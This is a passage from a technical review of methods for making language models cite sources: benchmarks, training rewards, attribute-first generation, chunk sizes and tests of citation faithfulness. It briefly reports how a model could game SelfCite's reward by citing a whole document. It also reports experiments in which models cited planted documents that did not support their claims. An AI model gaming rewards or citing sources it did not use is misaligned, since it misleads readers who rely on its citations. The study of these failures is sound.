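The passages are 100 words long and come from Wikipedia for the first two datasets and from a large collection of web pages for ELI5. The basic prompt contains an instruction, two worked examples and the five top-ranked passages from the search. Models at the time could read only a few thousand tokens at once, so the researchers also tried replacing the five passages with summaries of ten. In a second variant, the model could search again while writing. In a third, it answered without any passages, and a program then cited the most similar passage for each sentence.

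In the table, "correct" is the share of expected answers or claims that the response contains, and "recall" is citation recall. For lists, five correct items earn full marks. All figures are percentages.

| Model and method | ASQA correct | ASQA recall | QAMPARI correct | QAMPARI recall | ELI5 correct | ELI5 recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 5 passages | 40.4 | 73.6 | 20.8 | 20.5 | 12.0 | 51.1 |
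| ChatGPT, 10 summaries | 43.3 | 68.9 | 23.6 | 23.6 | 12.5 | 51.5 |
| ChatGPT, searching while writing | 32.4 | 58.3 | 17.2 | 14.9 | 13.4 | 45.6 |
| ChatGPT, from memory, cited afterwards | 38.3 | 26.7 | 32.9 | 10.0 | 18.6 | 15.5 |
| GPT-4, 5 passages | 41.3 | 68.5 | 22.2 | 25.9 | 14.2 | 44.0 |
| GPT-4, 20 passages | 44.4 | 73.0 | 29.6 | 27.4 | 18.3 | 48.5 |

The best-known finding is that on ELI5 even the best models left about half their sentences without complete support. This figure is based on recall, which is averaged over sentences, so the share of answers with at least one such sentence was presumably higher.

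The simplest prompt did about as well as the elaborate ones. Searching while writing mostly made the results worse, because the model had trouble writing detailed queries before it had seen any passages. Answering from memory gave more correct answers on two of the datasets, apparently because irrelevant passages in the input distract the model. But those answers often resembled none of the retrieved passages, so the program had little to cite.

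Some of the errors came from the search, since the top five passages contained only 56.8% of the expected ASQA answers. ChatGPT's responses contained 40.4%, so it also missed answers that were in the passages.

These models are long out of date, but the benchmark is still in use, and Schreieder and colleagues counted nine studies that had reused it. More recently, in *C2-Cite*, Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested many methods on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and reported citation F1, the harmonic mean of citation recall and precision. With the basic prompt, the model scored 57.9 on ASQA, 34.3 on ELI5 and 14.3 on QAMPARI. The best version of their own trained model scored 75.3, 54.8 and 29.6. ChatGPT's 2023 results work out at about 73, 51 and 21, so a small open model with special training now does slightly better than ChatGPT did with a prompt. Results for a model of this size can't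 show how well today's largest models cite.

### Citing while writing or afterwards

In the ALCE results, inline citation seems to do much better than citing afterwards, but the method used for citing afterwards was crude. It cited the passage most similar to each sentence, whether or not that passage supported the sentence.

*LongCite* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) made a fairer comparison, using Zhipu AI's GLM-4 to answer questions about long documents. When GLM-4 read the whole document and wrote its answer and citations in one pass, its citation F1 was 65.4, and its answers were 95% as correct as those it wrote without citations. When it answered first and then looked for supporting sentences, F1 was 57.3, but correctness didn't fall because adding the citations left the answers unchanged. When it wrote and cited in one pass but saw only sentences picked out by a search, F1 rose to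 79.1, while correctness fell to 79% of the uncited level.

Most other models in the study also answered less well when they had to cite. GPT-4o's correctness score fell from 78.2 to 69.4. Zhang and colleagues blame the format, which differs from what the models saw in training.

In *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion, using one 8-billion-parameter Llama model for almost every method. On ALCE, their strongest post-hoc system included 75% of the reference citations, compared with 37% for their strongest inline system. Human evaluators found every claim properly supported in 78% of post-hoc answers and 69% of inline ones. They also found citations that were invented or outside the reference set in 37% of post-hoc answers and 41% of inline ones.

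The strongest post-hoc system was the check-and-rewrite method of Li, Li and colleagues, which retrieves evidence repeatedly and can change the answer, so its lead may come more from the extra research than from when it cites. Some of the paper's numbers are also hard to interpret. On a fact-checking dataset, the inline method scored 94% for "correctness", defined as the harmonic mean of precision and recall, but included only 27% of the reference citations. If recall were 27%, that mean could not exceed 43%, so the researchers must have calculated one of the figures differently from how they describe it. Zhang and colleagues' comparison is easier to trust on the question of timing, and it suggests that citing in one pass improves the citations somewhat but makes the answer slightly worse.

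### Training on automatic signals

Gao, Yen and colleagues did not train a model, partly because they had no dataset of well-cited answers to train on. People could write such a dataset, as they did for LaMDA, but most later developers have generated the training signal automatically.

Scores for an answer's content and citations can themselves serve as a training signal. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, started with LLaMA-2 models that had learned to cite by imitating ChatGPT, then trained them further with rewards for correct content, citation recall and citation precision. A *holistic* reward gives one number for the whole answer, like WebGPT's reward model. *Fine-grained* rewards score parts of the answer separately, so if the third sentence has a useless citation, training can penalise that citation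 without penalising the rest.

The researchers used the rewards in reinforcement learning and in *rejection sampling*, which means drawing several answers from the model, keeping those with the highest reward and fine-tuning the model on them. Fine-grained rewards improved results more than holistic ones on almost every measure, especially with rejection sampling, and the trained models matched or beat ChatGPT on some measures. But as with answers selected by automatic recall, the scores may overstate the gain if the same entailment model is used for both the reward and the final score.

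LongCite generates example answers instead. It is designed for documents of up to 128,000 tokens (word fragments). Citing a whole document of that length is of little use, so LongCite cites individual sentences or short runs of them. Zhang and colleagues created the training data in four steps.

1. *Question and answer.* GLM-4 reads a document, writes a question about it and answers the question without citations.
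2. *Rough citations.* A search program uses the sentences of the answer to find relevant chunks of the document, each 128 word fragments long. GLM-4 marks which chunks support each statement.
3. *Exact citations.* The program adds the neighbouring text to each cited chunk, so that no sentence is cut off, and GLM-4 picks out the sentences that support the statement.
4. *Filtering.* The program discards any answer in which fewer than 20% of the statements have a citation, since the model probably wrote much of it from memory.

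The training data therefore comes from post-hoc attribution, but the model trained on it writes text and citations in one pass. This avoids the loss of correctness that GLM-4 showed when it had to cite as it wrote.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned two open models on the resulting 44,600 examples, mixed with general conversations. The one based on Llama 3.1 8B scored a citation F1 of 72.0 on LongBench-Cite, the paper's own benchmark, compared with 65.6 for GPT-4o and 19.7 for the standard Llama 3.1 8B with a prompt. It also outscored the four-step process that made its training data (65.8). Its citations averaged 85 word fragments, against 220 for GPT-4o's, so a reader has less to check. These scores aren't comparable with ALCE's, because the judge, GPT-4o, gives half marks for partial support and exempts sentences that need no source.

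The researchers checked GPT-4o's judgments by hand-rating 150 answers from three models. People and GPT-4o ranked the models in the same order, though people gave higher scores. GPT-4o marked down cited sentences with unclear references, such as "he" or "our method", that a reader can resolve from the surrounding text.

Training on cited answers also improved the answers themselves. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 71.7 for correctness, compared with 67.6 when trained on the same answers without citations. In the examples Zhang and colleagues compared by hand, the model trained without citations relied too much on the beginning of the document. They think writing citation numbers helps a model keep track of which parts it has covered. With a different dataset, Yu and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning on cited answers gave less correct responses than fine-tuning on the same answers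 without citations. Whether citing helps or harms an answer seems to depend on the training data and the task.

### SelfCite: rewarding what the answer depends on

LongCite's examples are only as accurate as GLM-4's judgement of which sentences support a statement. *SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead measures support using the model that writes the answer. If a statement depends on the cited sentences, the model should assign it a much lower probability when those sentences are removed from the context, and about the same probability as before when only those sentences are kept.

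Let *C* be the whole document, *E* the cited sentences and *r* the statement. The reward has two parts:

drop = log P(*r* | *C*) − log P(*r* | *C* without *E*)

hold = log P(*r* | *E*) − log P(*r* | *C*)

In the sum, the terms for the whole document cancel:

reward = log P(*r* | *E*) − log P(*r* | *C* without *E*)

Suppose the model gives a statement a probability of 0.20 with the whole document in its input, 0.02 without the cited sentences and 0.16 with only those sentences. The drop is ln(0.20/0.02) = 2.30 and the hold is ln(0.16/0.20) = −0.22, so the reward is 2.08. A second candidate citation leaves out a sentence that the statement needs. The probability is 0.10 without the cited sentences and 0.04 with only those sentences, so the drop is 0.69, the hold is −1.61 and the reward is −0.92. The program therefore ranks the first citation higher. Real statements have far smaller probabilities,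 but only the ratios affect the reward.

Chuang and colleagues applied the reward to the LongCite model in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the model writes its answer, generates ten candidate citations for each statement, and keeps the one with the highest reward. To avoid repeating this work for every answer, they also trained the model on about 2,000 pairs of answers that differed only in their citations, teaching it to prefer the better-cited one.

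| Version | Citation F1 on LongBench-Cite |
|---|---|
| LongCite 8B, as rerun for the comparison | 73.8 |
| With best-of-*n* sampling | 77.5 |
| With preference training | 77.9 |
| With both | 79.1 |

The total gain is 5.3 points, and preference training barely changed the correctness of the answers. The gain is more convincing than one from training on the test's own measure, because the reward uses the model's probabilities, while GPT-4o produces the final scores.

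A model can exploit this reward by citing the entire document, which gives a hold of exactly 0 and usually a very large drop. Chuang and colleagues therefore excluded candidates longer than 384 word fragments, unless they were a single sentence. When the worse citation in a preference pair was the shorter one, they also added random nearby sentences to it, so that the model couldn't learn simply to cite more. On one of the benchmark's datasets, training without this correction lowered F1 from 64.1 to 60.5, while training with it raised F1 to 71.5.

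If a document states a fact twice and the model cites only one of the statements, removing that statement causes almost no drop, even though the citation is good. The same happens if the model learned the fact in training. The reward measures dependence on the passage, which is closer than entailment to what a faithful citation requires, but it can undervalue a source that readers would find satisfactory.

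### Giving the marker a meaning

The rewards and examples described so far make the model more likely to write the right citation number, but the number is still an arbitrary symbol. Yu and colleagues argue that this is why models misplace and invent citations. In pre-training, a bracketed number can refer to anything, so the model learns only a weak connection between the number and a particular passage.

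A language model represents each word fragment as a vector, a long list of numbers. C2-Cite replaces the bracketed citation number with a special symbol whose vector is the average of the vectors of all the word fragments in the cited passage. As the model writes, a small classifier decides whether an ordinary word or a citation should come next. For a citation, the program compares the model's internal state with the vector of every passage and picks the closest match, so the model can't cite a passage it wasn't given. Training also encourages the model to give weight to recent citations as it writes the next words.

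The best version of C2-Cite averaged a citation F1 of 53.2 across ALCE's three datasets, compared with 50.3 for Front, the strongest earlier method in the comparison. The paper reports this 2.9-point gain as a 5.8% improvement, which is a relative figure. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data averaged only 32.8, and this comparison better isolates the effect of C2-Cite's design. Without the passage vectors, C2-Cite's average falls to about 38, so they account for most of its advantage over ordinary fine-tuning.

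Averaging probably preserves the topic of a passage better than its details. Two passages about the same bridge may have similar vectors even if only one gives the opening date, and a reader needs the citation to distinguish them.

*CAGE* (2026) chooses an answer's citations before writing its claims. A trained model draws a map linking the question to useful documents and those documents to the points the answer should make, so each point has a fixed set of citations. A second model writes the answer from the map. If the map contains no points that the documents support, the system declines to answer.

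### Requiring the exact passage

A correct passage number can still leave the reader with a page to search. Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, present FullCite, in which the model follows each claim with a document's identifier and a word-for-word quotation from it. They compared three ways of enforcing this:

- *Instruction only.* The prompt describes the format and the program accepts whatever the model writes.
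- *Constrained writing.* As in GopherCite, the program allows only continuations that fit the format and match the document. After a failure, the model starts again, up to three times.
- *Repair afterwards.* The model writes freely, and the program replaces an inexact quotation with the most similar passage in the cited document, provided they share enough words.

The table shows how much the quotations overlapped with the evidence marked as correct, on a scale from 0 to 100. The first number in each cell is for Qwen3 8B and the second for Gemma 3 12B, both small open models. BioASQ contains biomedical questions, and ExpertQA covers 32 fields.

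| Method | ASQA | BioASQ | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 12.8 / 12.4 | 6.2 / 28.8 | 5.6 / 16.0 |
| Constrained writing | 55.1 / 30.0 | 17.4 / 20.8 | 27.2 / 27.3 |
| Repair afterwards | 61.9 / 41.8 | 24.2 / 20.9 | 28.4 / 30.1 |

Enforcement helped in most cases, but on BioASQ it made Gemma's results worse. Even when the program guaranteed an exact quotation, the model often quoted a different passage from the one marked as correct. Repair probably did better than constraint because a single wrong word doesn't force the model to start again.

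Both kinds of enforcement also made the system decline to answer more often. On ASQA, it declined 56.6% of questions with constrained writing and 41.7% with repair, compared with almost none under instruction alone. If the scores exclude those refusals, some of the large improvement on ASQA may come from skipping difficult questions.

Low overlap doesn't always mean a bad citation, because a document can support a claim in more than one place. When GPT-5.4 judged whether the quotations supported their claims, all three methods scored well. Yeginbergen and colleagues are also cautious about these scores, because the model writes the claim and the quotation together, so the two tend to look alike even when the quotation doesn't establish the claim.

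Each BioASQ question came with five documents, but when the models were only instructed to cite, 81.8% of their citations went to the first two. Enforcing the citation format hardly changed this share. On BioASQ's yes/no questions, the models seldom cited anything unless the program required it.

### Pointers that software checks

Model providers can build such checks into the interface that developers use. The developer submits documents along with a question, and the software divides the documents into units such as sentences. The model indicates which units it is citing, and the software returns each citation as separate data pointing to a location in the document. A website can then highlight the cited passage without relying on a bracketed number in the answer. Anthropic launched such an interface, the Citations API, for its Claude models in January 2025.

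Such an interface can guarantee that the cited document was among those submitted and that the passage exists at the stated location. If the software copies the quotation from the stored document, it can also guarantee the wording. The interface can't guarantee that the passage supports the claim. For example, a citation can pass all these checks even if the model wrongly states that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1923 and quotes a sentence saying that work began that year.

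Chuang and colleagues tested the Citations API on LongBench-Cite with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic has since replaced several times. The API had an overall citation F1 of 81.3, the highest in their comparison. SelfCite reached 79.1 with a much smaller model. The API initially failed to split Chinese text properly and cited passages of about 800 tokens, so the researchers split the text themselves.

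The API seldom cited an irrelevant passage, but the passages it cited often supported only part of a statement, and some statements that needed a citation had none. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from several pages, 94.1% of the API's citations were relevant to their statements, but citation recall was only 61.9%. On summaries of government reports, the figures were 99.2% and 79.4%.

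## Selecting the evidence before writing

A model that writes and cites in one pass can produce a sentence that none of its passages fully supports, and can then at best cite the closest one. In *attribute-first generation*, the system first copies exact stretches of text, called spans, from the source documents. It then writes sentences from these spans and cites them as the sources.

Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues introduced the method in *Attribute First, then Generate* (2024), mainly so that readers would not have to search through whole cited pages. They wanted each citation to cover everything in its sentence and to contain as little else as possible.

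### Select, plan, write

The system starts with a set of documents and, for question answering, a question. It then works in three steps.

1. *Select.* The model copies out, word for word, the spans that help answer the question or, for a summary, the most important ones. The prompt asks for about 100 words in total for an answer and about 200 for a summary.
2. *Plan.* The model sorts the spans into groups, called clusters, and puts the clusters in order. Each cluster will become one sentence.
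3. *Write.* The model writes one sentence at a time, using that sentence's cluster and the sentences it has already written.

If *s*ᵢ is the *i*th sentence and *C*ᵢ its cluster, the writing step looks for the next sentence that maximises:

P(*s*ᵢ₊₁ | *s*₁, …, *s*ᵢ, *C*ᵢ₊₁)

The formula doesn't include the clusters of other sentences, so in principle a sentence can't draw on evidence missing from its own citation. It includes the earlier sentences to make the text read well. Slobodkin and colleagues compared 113 sentences generated with and without the earlier sentences as input, and about 30% were more cohesive with them. Without them, a summary about a celebrity divorce gave both spouses' full names in all five of its sentences.

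A constructed example with two short documents shows the steps.

> Document A: The first Tay Bridge opened in 1878. Its central spans fell during a storm on 28 December 1879 while a train was crossing.
>
> Document B: A court of inquiry blamed poor design, construction and maintenance. The designer, Thomas Bouch, had made no special allowance for wind. A replacement opened in 1887.
>
> Question: When did the first Tay Bridge collapse, and why?

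Suppose the model returns four strings in the selection step.

| | String | Found in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its central spans fell during a storm on 28 December 1879 | A |
| 2 | A court of inquiry blamed poor design, construction and maintenance | B |
| 3 | had made no special allowance for wind | B |
| 4 | everyone on board died | neither |

A program searches the documents for each string and drops the fourth, which is true but appears in neither document. The model then puts string 1 in one cluster and strings 2 and 3 in another. It writes "The first Tay Bridge collapsed in a storm on 28 December 1879." from the first cluster. It then uses that sentence and the second cluster to write "An inquiry blamed its design, construction and maintenance, and its designer had made no special allowance for wind." Each sentence cites the strings in its cluster.

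Searching for matching strings is enough for a prompted model. For the smaller models they fine-tuned, Slobodkin and colleagues used constrained copying, which limits the model to wording found in the source, much as in GopherCite. The program also requires at least three words per span and allows at most two spans per cluster.

The researchers also tested a variant that plans and writes in a single call. After the selection step, the model states which spans it will combine, writes the resulting sentence, and repeats this until it has used all the selected spans. It then writes a smoother final version, and the program links each final sentence to the spans in its plan.

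This variant departs from the formula because the model has every span in its input while it writes, and the smoothing can change a sentence after its evidence has been fixed. Even the version with separate calls doesn't follow the formula strictly. Its input contains the source text up to the last selected span, with markers around the selected parts, so the model can also read the unmarked text. In the Tay Bridge example, it could name Thomas Bouch, although his name is outside string 3.

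### Results against inline citation

Slobodkin and colleagues used the December 2023 version of Google's Gemini Pro for both methods. For inline citation they used the ALCE prompt, whose citations point to whole documents. They tested both methods on 45 long-answer questions and 65 sets of news articles to summarise. Human raters compared inline citation with the variant that plans and writes in one call. The last two rows of the table are automatic counts.

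| | Answers, inline | Answers, attribute-first | Summaries, inline | Summaries, attribute-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences fully supported (%) | 87.6 | 94.4 | 89.3 | 79.9 |
| Time to check support (seconds) | 59 | 35 | 47 | 22 |
| Fluency (1 to 5) | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.7 | 4.9 |
| Helpfulness (1 to 5) | 4.7 | 4.5 | | |
| Cited text per sentence (tokens) | 2,153 | 48 | 844 | 75 |
| Sentences without a citation (%) | 26.9 | 0.0 | 3.4 | 1.5 |

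Checking took 41% less time for answers and 53% less for summaries, while the cited text shrank by a factor of 45 for answers and 11 for summaries. Time fell less than length partly because the raters who checked inline citations must have skimmed, since 2,153 tokens is too much to read in 59 seconds. Skimming also makes their verdicts less certain.

The lead in support for answers is weaker evidence than the loss for summaries. Answers rarely exceeded three sentences, so 45 of them contain at most about 135 sentences, and a gap of 6.8 points on so few could be chance. Summaries usually had at least seven sentences each, which makes the 9.4-point loss harder to dismiss. The raters also agreed only moderately with one another, with a kappa of 0.37 on 101 sentences that three people each judged.

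However, the human score for inline answers is probably too high. If 26.9% of sentences had no citation and each of those counted as a failure, the score could be at most 73.1. It was 87.6, so it apparently leaves out most of the uncited sentences. Counting them as failures would lower the score to roughly 64%, so a reader who wants a source for every sentence gains more from attribute-first generation than the table suggests.

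Auto-AIS scores also favor attribute-first answers but exaggerate the difference, at 89.3 versus 49.8 for inline answers. Part of that gap may arise because the entailment model has to find support in a whole web page for inline answers, but in only a few dozen words for attribute-first ones.

"Attribute First, then Generate" also compares its method with citing afterwards. Gemini wrote the text without citations, and RARR's questions were then used to find supporting paragraphs in the few documents Gemini had been given, without editing the text. The attribute-first variant scored much higher on auto-AIS for answers (89.3 against 50.2) and slightly higher for summaries (72.8 against 67.8). The citations added afterwards were also about three times as long for answers and nearly twice as long for summaries.

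### Why summaries lost support

The writing model tends to add details from the text next to the selected spans. In one summary, the model wrote that Obama's campaign finance report showed he could still attract major cash, but the cited span referred only to "the president's campaign finance report", so it did not support the name. A sentence naming Thomas Bouch would also be unsupported if his name appeared only in the text next to the selected span.

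Raters marked 109 sentences as unsupported, and about 42% of those had partial support. The details missing from the cited span were often in the same source sentence or the one beside it, so a reader who opened the document could find them quickly. This doesn't explain the other 58%, which had no partial support.

If neighbouring text is the problem, writing each sentence in a separate call should help, because the model then has only one cluster marked in its input. Summaries scored 79.5 on auto-AIS with separate calls, compared with 72.8 when the model planned and wrote in one call. But answers scored only 78.7 with separate calls, compared with 89.3 in one call. Separate calls also moved the wording of both summaries and answers further from the reference texts that people had approved.

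### What the extra steps cost

The single-call variant needs two model calls, one to select evidence and one to plan and write. With the Gemini model available at the time, an answer took 9.6 seconds, compared with 6.7 for inline citation, and a summary took 50.2 seconds, compared with 9.2. The model processed about 1.6 times as much input as it did with inline citation for an answer, and 2.3 times as much for a summary. Current models are faster, but the method still has to process the documents more than once. Writing each sentence separately adds a call per sentence.

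Selection errors also carry forward. The later steps can leave out an irrelevant span, but they cannot add evidence that the selection step missed. If the selection step had overlooked Document B, the answer about the Tay Bridge would have omitted the cause, even though a good source was available.

Fine-tuned versions did much worse than prompted ones. Slobodkin and colleagues trained PRIMERA, a summarization model with 447 million parameters, on a few hundred examples for each task. With a separate model for each step, it scored 52.7 on auto-AIS for answers and 64.4 for summaries. Combining selection and planning lowered these scores to 44.9 and 48.9. Much of the weakness came from where the spans began and ended. Extending every cited span to its full sentence raised the combined version's summary score from 48.9 to 83.9. PRIMERA is far smaller than Gemini, so these results are weak evidence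 of how well a large model would do after fine-tuning.

The method has no way to handle a question that the documents don't answer. The researchers prompt the model to select spans that answer the question and to plan at least two sentences, without giving it an option to decline. Their experiments could not expose this problem because they kept only questions that already had a useful and fully supported answer in the data. A developer could make the system decline when no selected span passes the string search, but the model could still copy an irrelevant span that passes.

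### Quotations, questions and alternating steps

Other methods also settle some of the evidence or content early, but leave the model with more or less freedom in the wording.

*SEMQA* (Schuster, Lelkes and colleagues, 2023) puts the copied text into the answer itself. The model joins exact quotations with short passages of its own and marks the source of each quotation. In the sentence *The song "I'll Be Home for Christmas" was originally released by "Bing Crosby" in "1943"*, the parts in quotation marks come from a source and the rest is connecting text. The researchers had people write 4,009 such answers to 1,376 questions that each have several correct answers, such as who plays the Beast in *Beauty and the Beast*.

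Because the facts are copied, a program can score an answer without an entailment model. It compares the quoted words with those that human writers chose from the same source, then combines the result with a measure of how closely the whole text resembles a human answer. Unlike ALCE's citation scores, the combined score doesn't reward wholesale copying. A system that copied the first five sentences of every source covered about 94% of the expected short answers, but its combined score was 30.9. The best fine-tuned model, a version of Google's Flan-T5, scored 78.6, and the best prompted model, a version of PaLM 2, scored 66.2.

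Fine-tuning beat prompting here, unlike in the attribute-first experiments. This could be because the training answers were written for exactly this task, or because the largest Flan-T5 has many times more parameters than PRIMERA.

In a user study, raters needed less than half as much time per word for semi-extractive answers as for answers with ordinary inline citations. The semi-extractive answers were longer, so the saving per answer was smaller. Raters also found them more correct but slightly less fluent, and found their attributions more helpful. Answers that people had written in the same format scored almost perfectly for fluency, so the model caused the lower fluency, not the format.

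An exact quotation can still fail to answer the question. PaLM 2's answer to a question about the Beast named Kristin Kreuk and Jay Ryan as the actors in the title roles of the 2012 series, but didn't specify which of them plays the Beast. Schuster and colleagues also warn that a quotation can mislead when the connecting text takes it out of context. Slobodkin and colleagues consider the format too restrictive for summaries, which often need to restate several sources in new words.

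*Learning to Plan and Generate Text with Citations* (2024) uses questions instead of spans as the plan. The model first produces a *blueprint*, a list of questions that the text should answer, and then the text. In one version it writes the questions, and in the other it copies them from its input. Datasets rarely include such plans, so the researchers trained a separate model to generate questions from paragraphs. A question determines what a sentence should be about, but not which words in a source must support it.

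ReClaim (2025) alternates between reference passages and claims within one text. The model produces each passage before writing the claim that rests on it, the reverse of FullCite's order.

### Supporting one fact at a time

A sentence often contains several facts, and a reader may doubt only one of them. *LAQuer* (Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2025) therefore lets readers highlight part of a finished text and ask for its source. The system rewrites the highlighted words as a standalone statement, for instance by replacing "they" with "consumers". It then prompts a language model to copy the source spans that support the statement. If the text came from attribute-first generation, the search covers only the spans already attached to the sentence.

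Human-marked data on news summaries suggest how much reading this could save. Supporting a whole sentence took 231 characters of source text on average, and supporting a single fact took 128, or 45% less. Hirsch and colleagues report a saving of 54%, but they compare the 128 characters with the amount needed when single facts are supported by full source sentences.

The study also tested attribute-first generation more strictly than the original evaluation did. The researchers split each text into single facts and scored the citations twice, first with each fact as worded and then with its pronouns resolved and missing context added. Adding the context lowered the auto-AIS score from 80.3 to 58.0 for attribute-first summaries and from 88.0 to 83.9 for answers. When the researchers checked the completed facts by hand, they found that the cited spans supported only about 54% of them in each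 task, while whole documents supported about 91%.

The researchers judged the sample by hand themselves, and it had only 20 texts per method and task. Still, the Tay Bridge example shows the cause. String 1 begins with "Its central spans" and never names the bridge, so a reader who sees only that string can't tell what fell. Narrowing the citation further made this worse. When a language model picked out the part of an attribute-first citation that supported each fact in a summary, the cited text shrank from 33 to about 15 content words, and hand-judged support fell from 54% to 32%.

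### Are shorter citations better?

In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested length more directly by dividing each document into chunks of *k* consecutive sentences, with *k* set to 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32. Whatever the chunk size, the model received the whole document, then wrote an answer and cited chunks by number in the same pass.

Larger chunks also mean more cited text, which could raise the scores by itself. The researchers therefore defined citation volume as:

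*V* = number of cited chunks × *k*

They then compared only statements with similar volumes. Three cited sentences and one cited chunk of three sentences both have a volume of 3. Four open models with 8 billion to 120 billion parameters answered 585 English questions from LongBench-Cite, producing 60,976 statements. A language model judged the citations, and its verdicts on citation F1 agreed with human verdicts for 81% of a sample of 200 statements.

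Single sentences never gave the best citation F1 where a larger chunk was available. Across 16 combinations of four models and four ranges for the number of sentences cited, F1 peaked at chunks of four or eight sentences in 12 cases and at 16 or 32 in the other four. For Llama 3.3 70B, with between 8 and 15 sentences cited, F1 rose from 0.37 with single sentences to 0.67 with chunks of eight. Moving from single sentences to the chunk size with the best citations changed answer correctness by only −2.3% to +4.4%, depending on the model.

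In one example, the model gave the correct answer about the family of a nobleman called Alberic III but cited only the sentence that names him. The family relationship was in the surrounding sentences. With chunks of three sentences, the same choice would have included all the evidence.

The best chunk size depended on the task. When 16 to 31 sentences were cited, Llama 3.3 70B did best with chunks of four sentences on HotpotQA, where the evidence consists of facts in different places. Chunks of 16 were best for summaries of government reports, where the evidence comes in long continuous passages. Wang and colleagues chose one size per dataset using half of the questions and applied it to the other half. Citation F1 was 16% to 30% higher than with single sentences.

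Chunk size can also change which model scores higher. In the same range of volume, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.54 and GPT-OSS 120B scored 0.39 with two-sentence chunks. With four-sentence chunks, they scored 0.55 and 0.69. The researchers argue that short citations limit larger models in particular, but the pattern is uneven. The 120B model gained 97% from larger chunks in this range and only 5% in the next range up.

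These results are weaker evidence against short citations than they seem. The precision score counts a chunk as correct if any part of it is relevant, which favours large chunks. If a model cites 16 consecutive sentences and one of them fully supports the claim, recall is 1 however the text is divided into chunks, but the other scores depend on the division.

| Sentences per chunk | Chunks cited | Precision | F1 |
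|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 16 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The reader gets the same text each time. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this leniency but respond that recall, which the leniency can't affect, fell at the largest chunk size in 14 of the 16 comparisons. That is good evidence against very large chunks, but it doesn't show that paragraphs work better than sentences. With two-sentence chunks, GPT-OSS 120B had a precision of 0.31, which limits F1 to 0.47 even with perfect recall, so much of the rise in F1 to 0.77 with larger chunks must come from higher precision. Better evidence for paragraphs is that the two largest models' recall peaked with eight-sentence chunks when they cited 16 to 31 sentences.

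Matching by volume also compares different kinds of statement. When each chunk is one sentence, a model has to list at least eight chunks to cite eight or more sentences, which Llama 3.3 70B did for 339 statements. When each chunk is eight sentences, a single citation is enough, and 1,077 statements fell in the same range. Statements for which a model lists ten separate sentences may be harder to support, or the model may be citing at random.

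None of this tests attribute-first generation itself. Wang and colleagues' models had to cite fixed-size pieces while writing, whereas a selection step can copy half a sentence or several sentences, as the evidence requires. But the hand-judged results from LAQuer also suggest that a very short span often leaves out the words that identify who or what it is about.

Wang and colleagues did not measure how long people take to check citations of different sizes, but while annotating, they often had to read beyond citations of one or two sentences, and with chunks of 16 or more sentences, they spent most of their effort finding the relevant part. Highlighting the exact span within its paragraph could avoid both problems. Slobodkin and colleagues timed their raters in an interface that contained the source documents and supported highlighted citations, so the time the raters saved probably came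 from seeing spans in context and may not carry over to isolated fragments.

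## Whether the model used the source it cites

Writing from selected passages limits the text a model is given, but the model can still use what it learned in training. It will answer "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany, with or without documents. If a retrieved passage names Berlin as the capital, the model can cite it, and the citation will pass the AIS test and any sound entailment check. The answer looks the same whether the model took the fact from the passage or cited the passage for a fact it had already learned.

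Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call the second case *post-rationalization*. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, is the common name for answering from retrieved documents.) They define a *faithful citation* by three conditions:

1. The cited document is among those the system retrieved.
2. The document supports the claim.
3. The document causally influenced the claim.

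The usual scores test only the second condition. Testing the third requires changing the model's input and comparing the outputs. If someone alters the relevant fact in the cited document, the model should change its claim or rely on other evidence. If someone adds an irrelevant document, the citations should stay the same as long as the answer does.

### Planting words in the wrong document

Wallat and colleagues tested the second prediction on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents and cite them. They used 1,444 factual questions from Natural Questions, with five Wikipedia passages for each. After the model answered, they took a short phrase it had cited, usually about four word fragments long, and appended it to a document that did not support the claim. The model then answered again with the altered document in its input.

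When asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, the model named Carl Weathers and cited two passages. The researchers added "Carl Weathers" to the end of an article about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, and the model cited that article too.

| Where the phrase was planted | Phrase reappeared in the new answer | Doctored document cited for it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random document | 936 of 1,344 | 116 | 12% |
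| A document the model judged relevant but did not cite | 476 of 702 | 273 | 57% |
| A document the model cited for another statement | 525 of 829 | 290 | 55% |

The paper's abstract reports that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. That figure comes from the worst of the three conditions, in which the model cited 57% of the doctored documents. The experiment did not measure what share of the model's ordinary citations are unfaithful. In the *Rocky* example, the two original citations stayed in place and may well have been faithful.

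Adding the right name to a relevant document might also bring it close to supporting the claim. The published version, *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (2025), checks for this. When the model had only the doctored document, it reproduced the statement 14% to 21% of the time, compared with roughly 30% to 40% when it had documents it had originally cited. The researchers conclude that most of the doctored documents did not contain the claim. That seems right, but the low rate for the originally cited documents shows that the test is noisy.

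Khan and Bhuyan (*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, 2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model. They required exactly one citation per sentence, so a planted passage could be cited only if it replaced the original citation. The citation moved to the planted passage in 14.0% of cases on Natural Questions, 14.8% and 9.1% on two other Wikipedia-based datasets, and 2.9% on a dataset of web passages. These rates are lower than the earlier experiment's 57% partly because they include answers in which the planted phrase did not reappear. Including such answers in the earlier experiment would reduce its rate to 39%.

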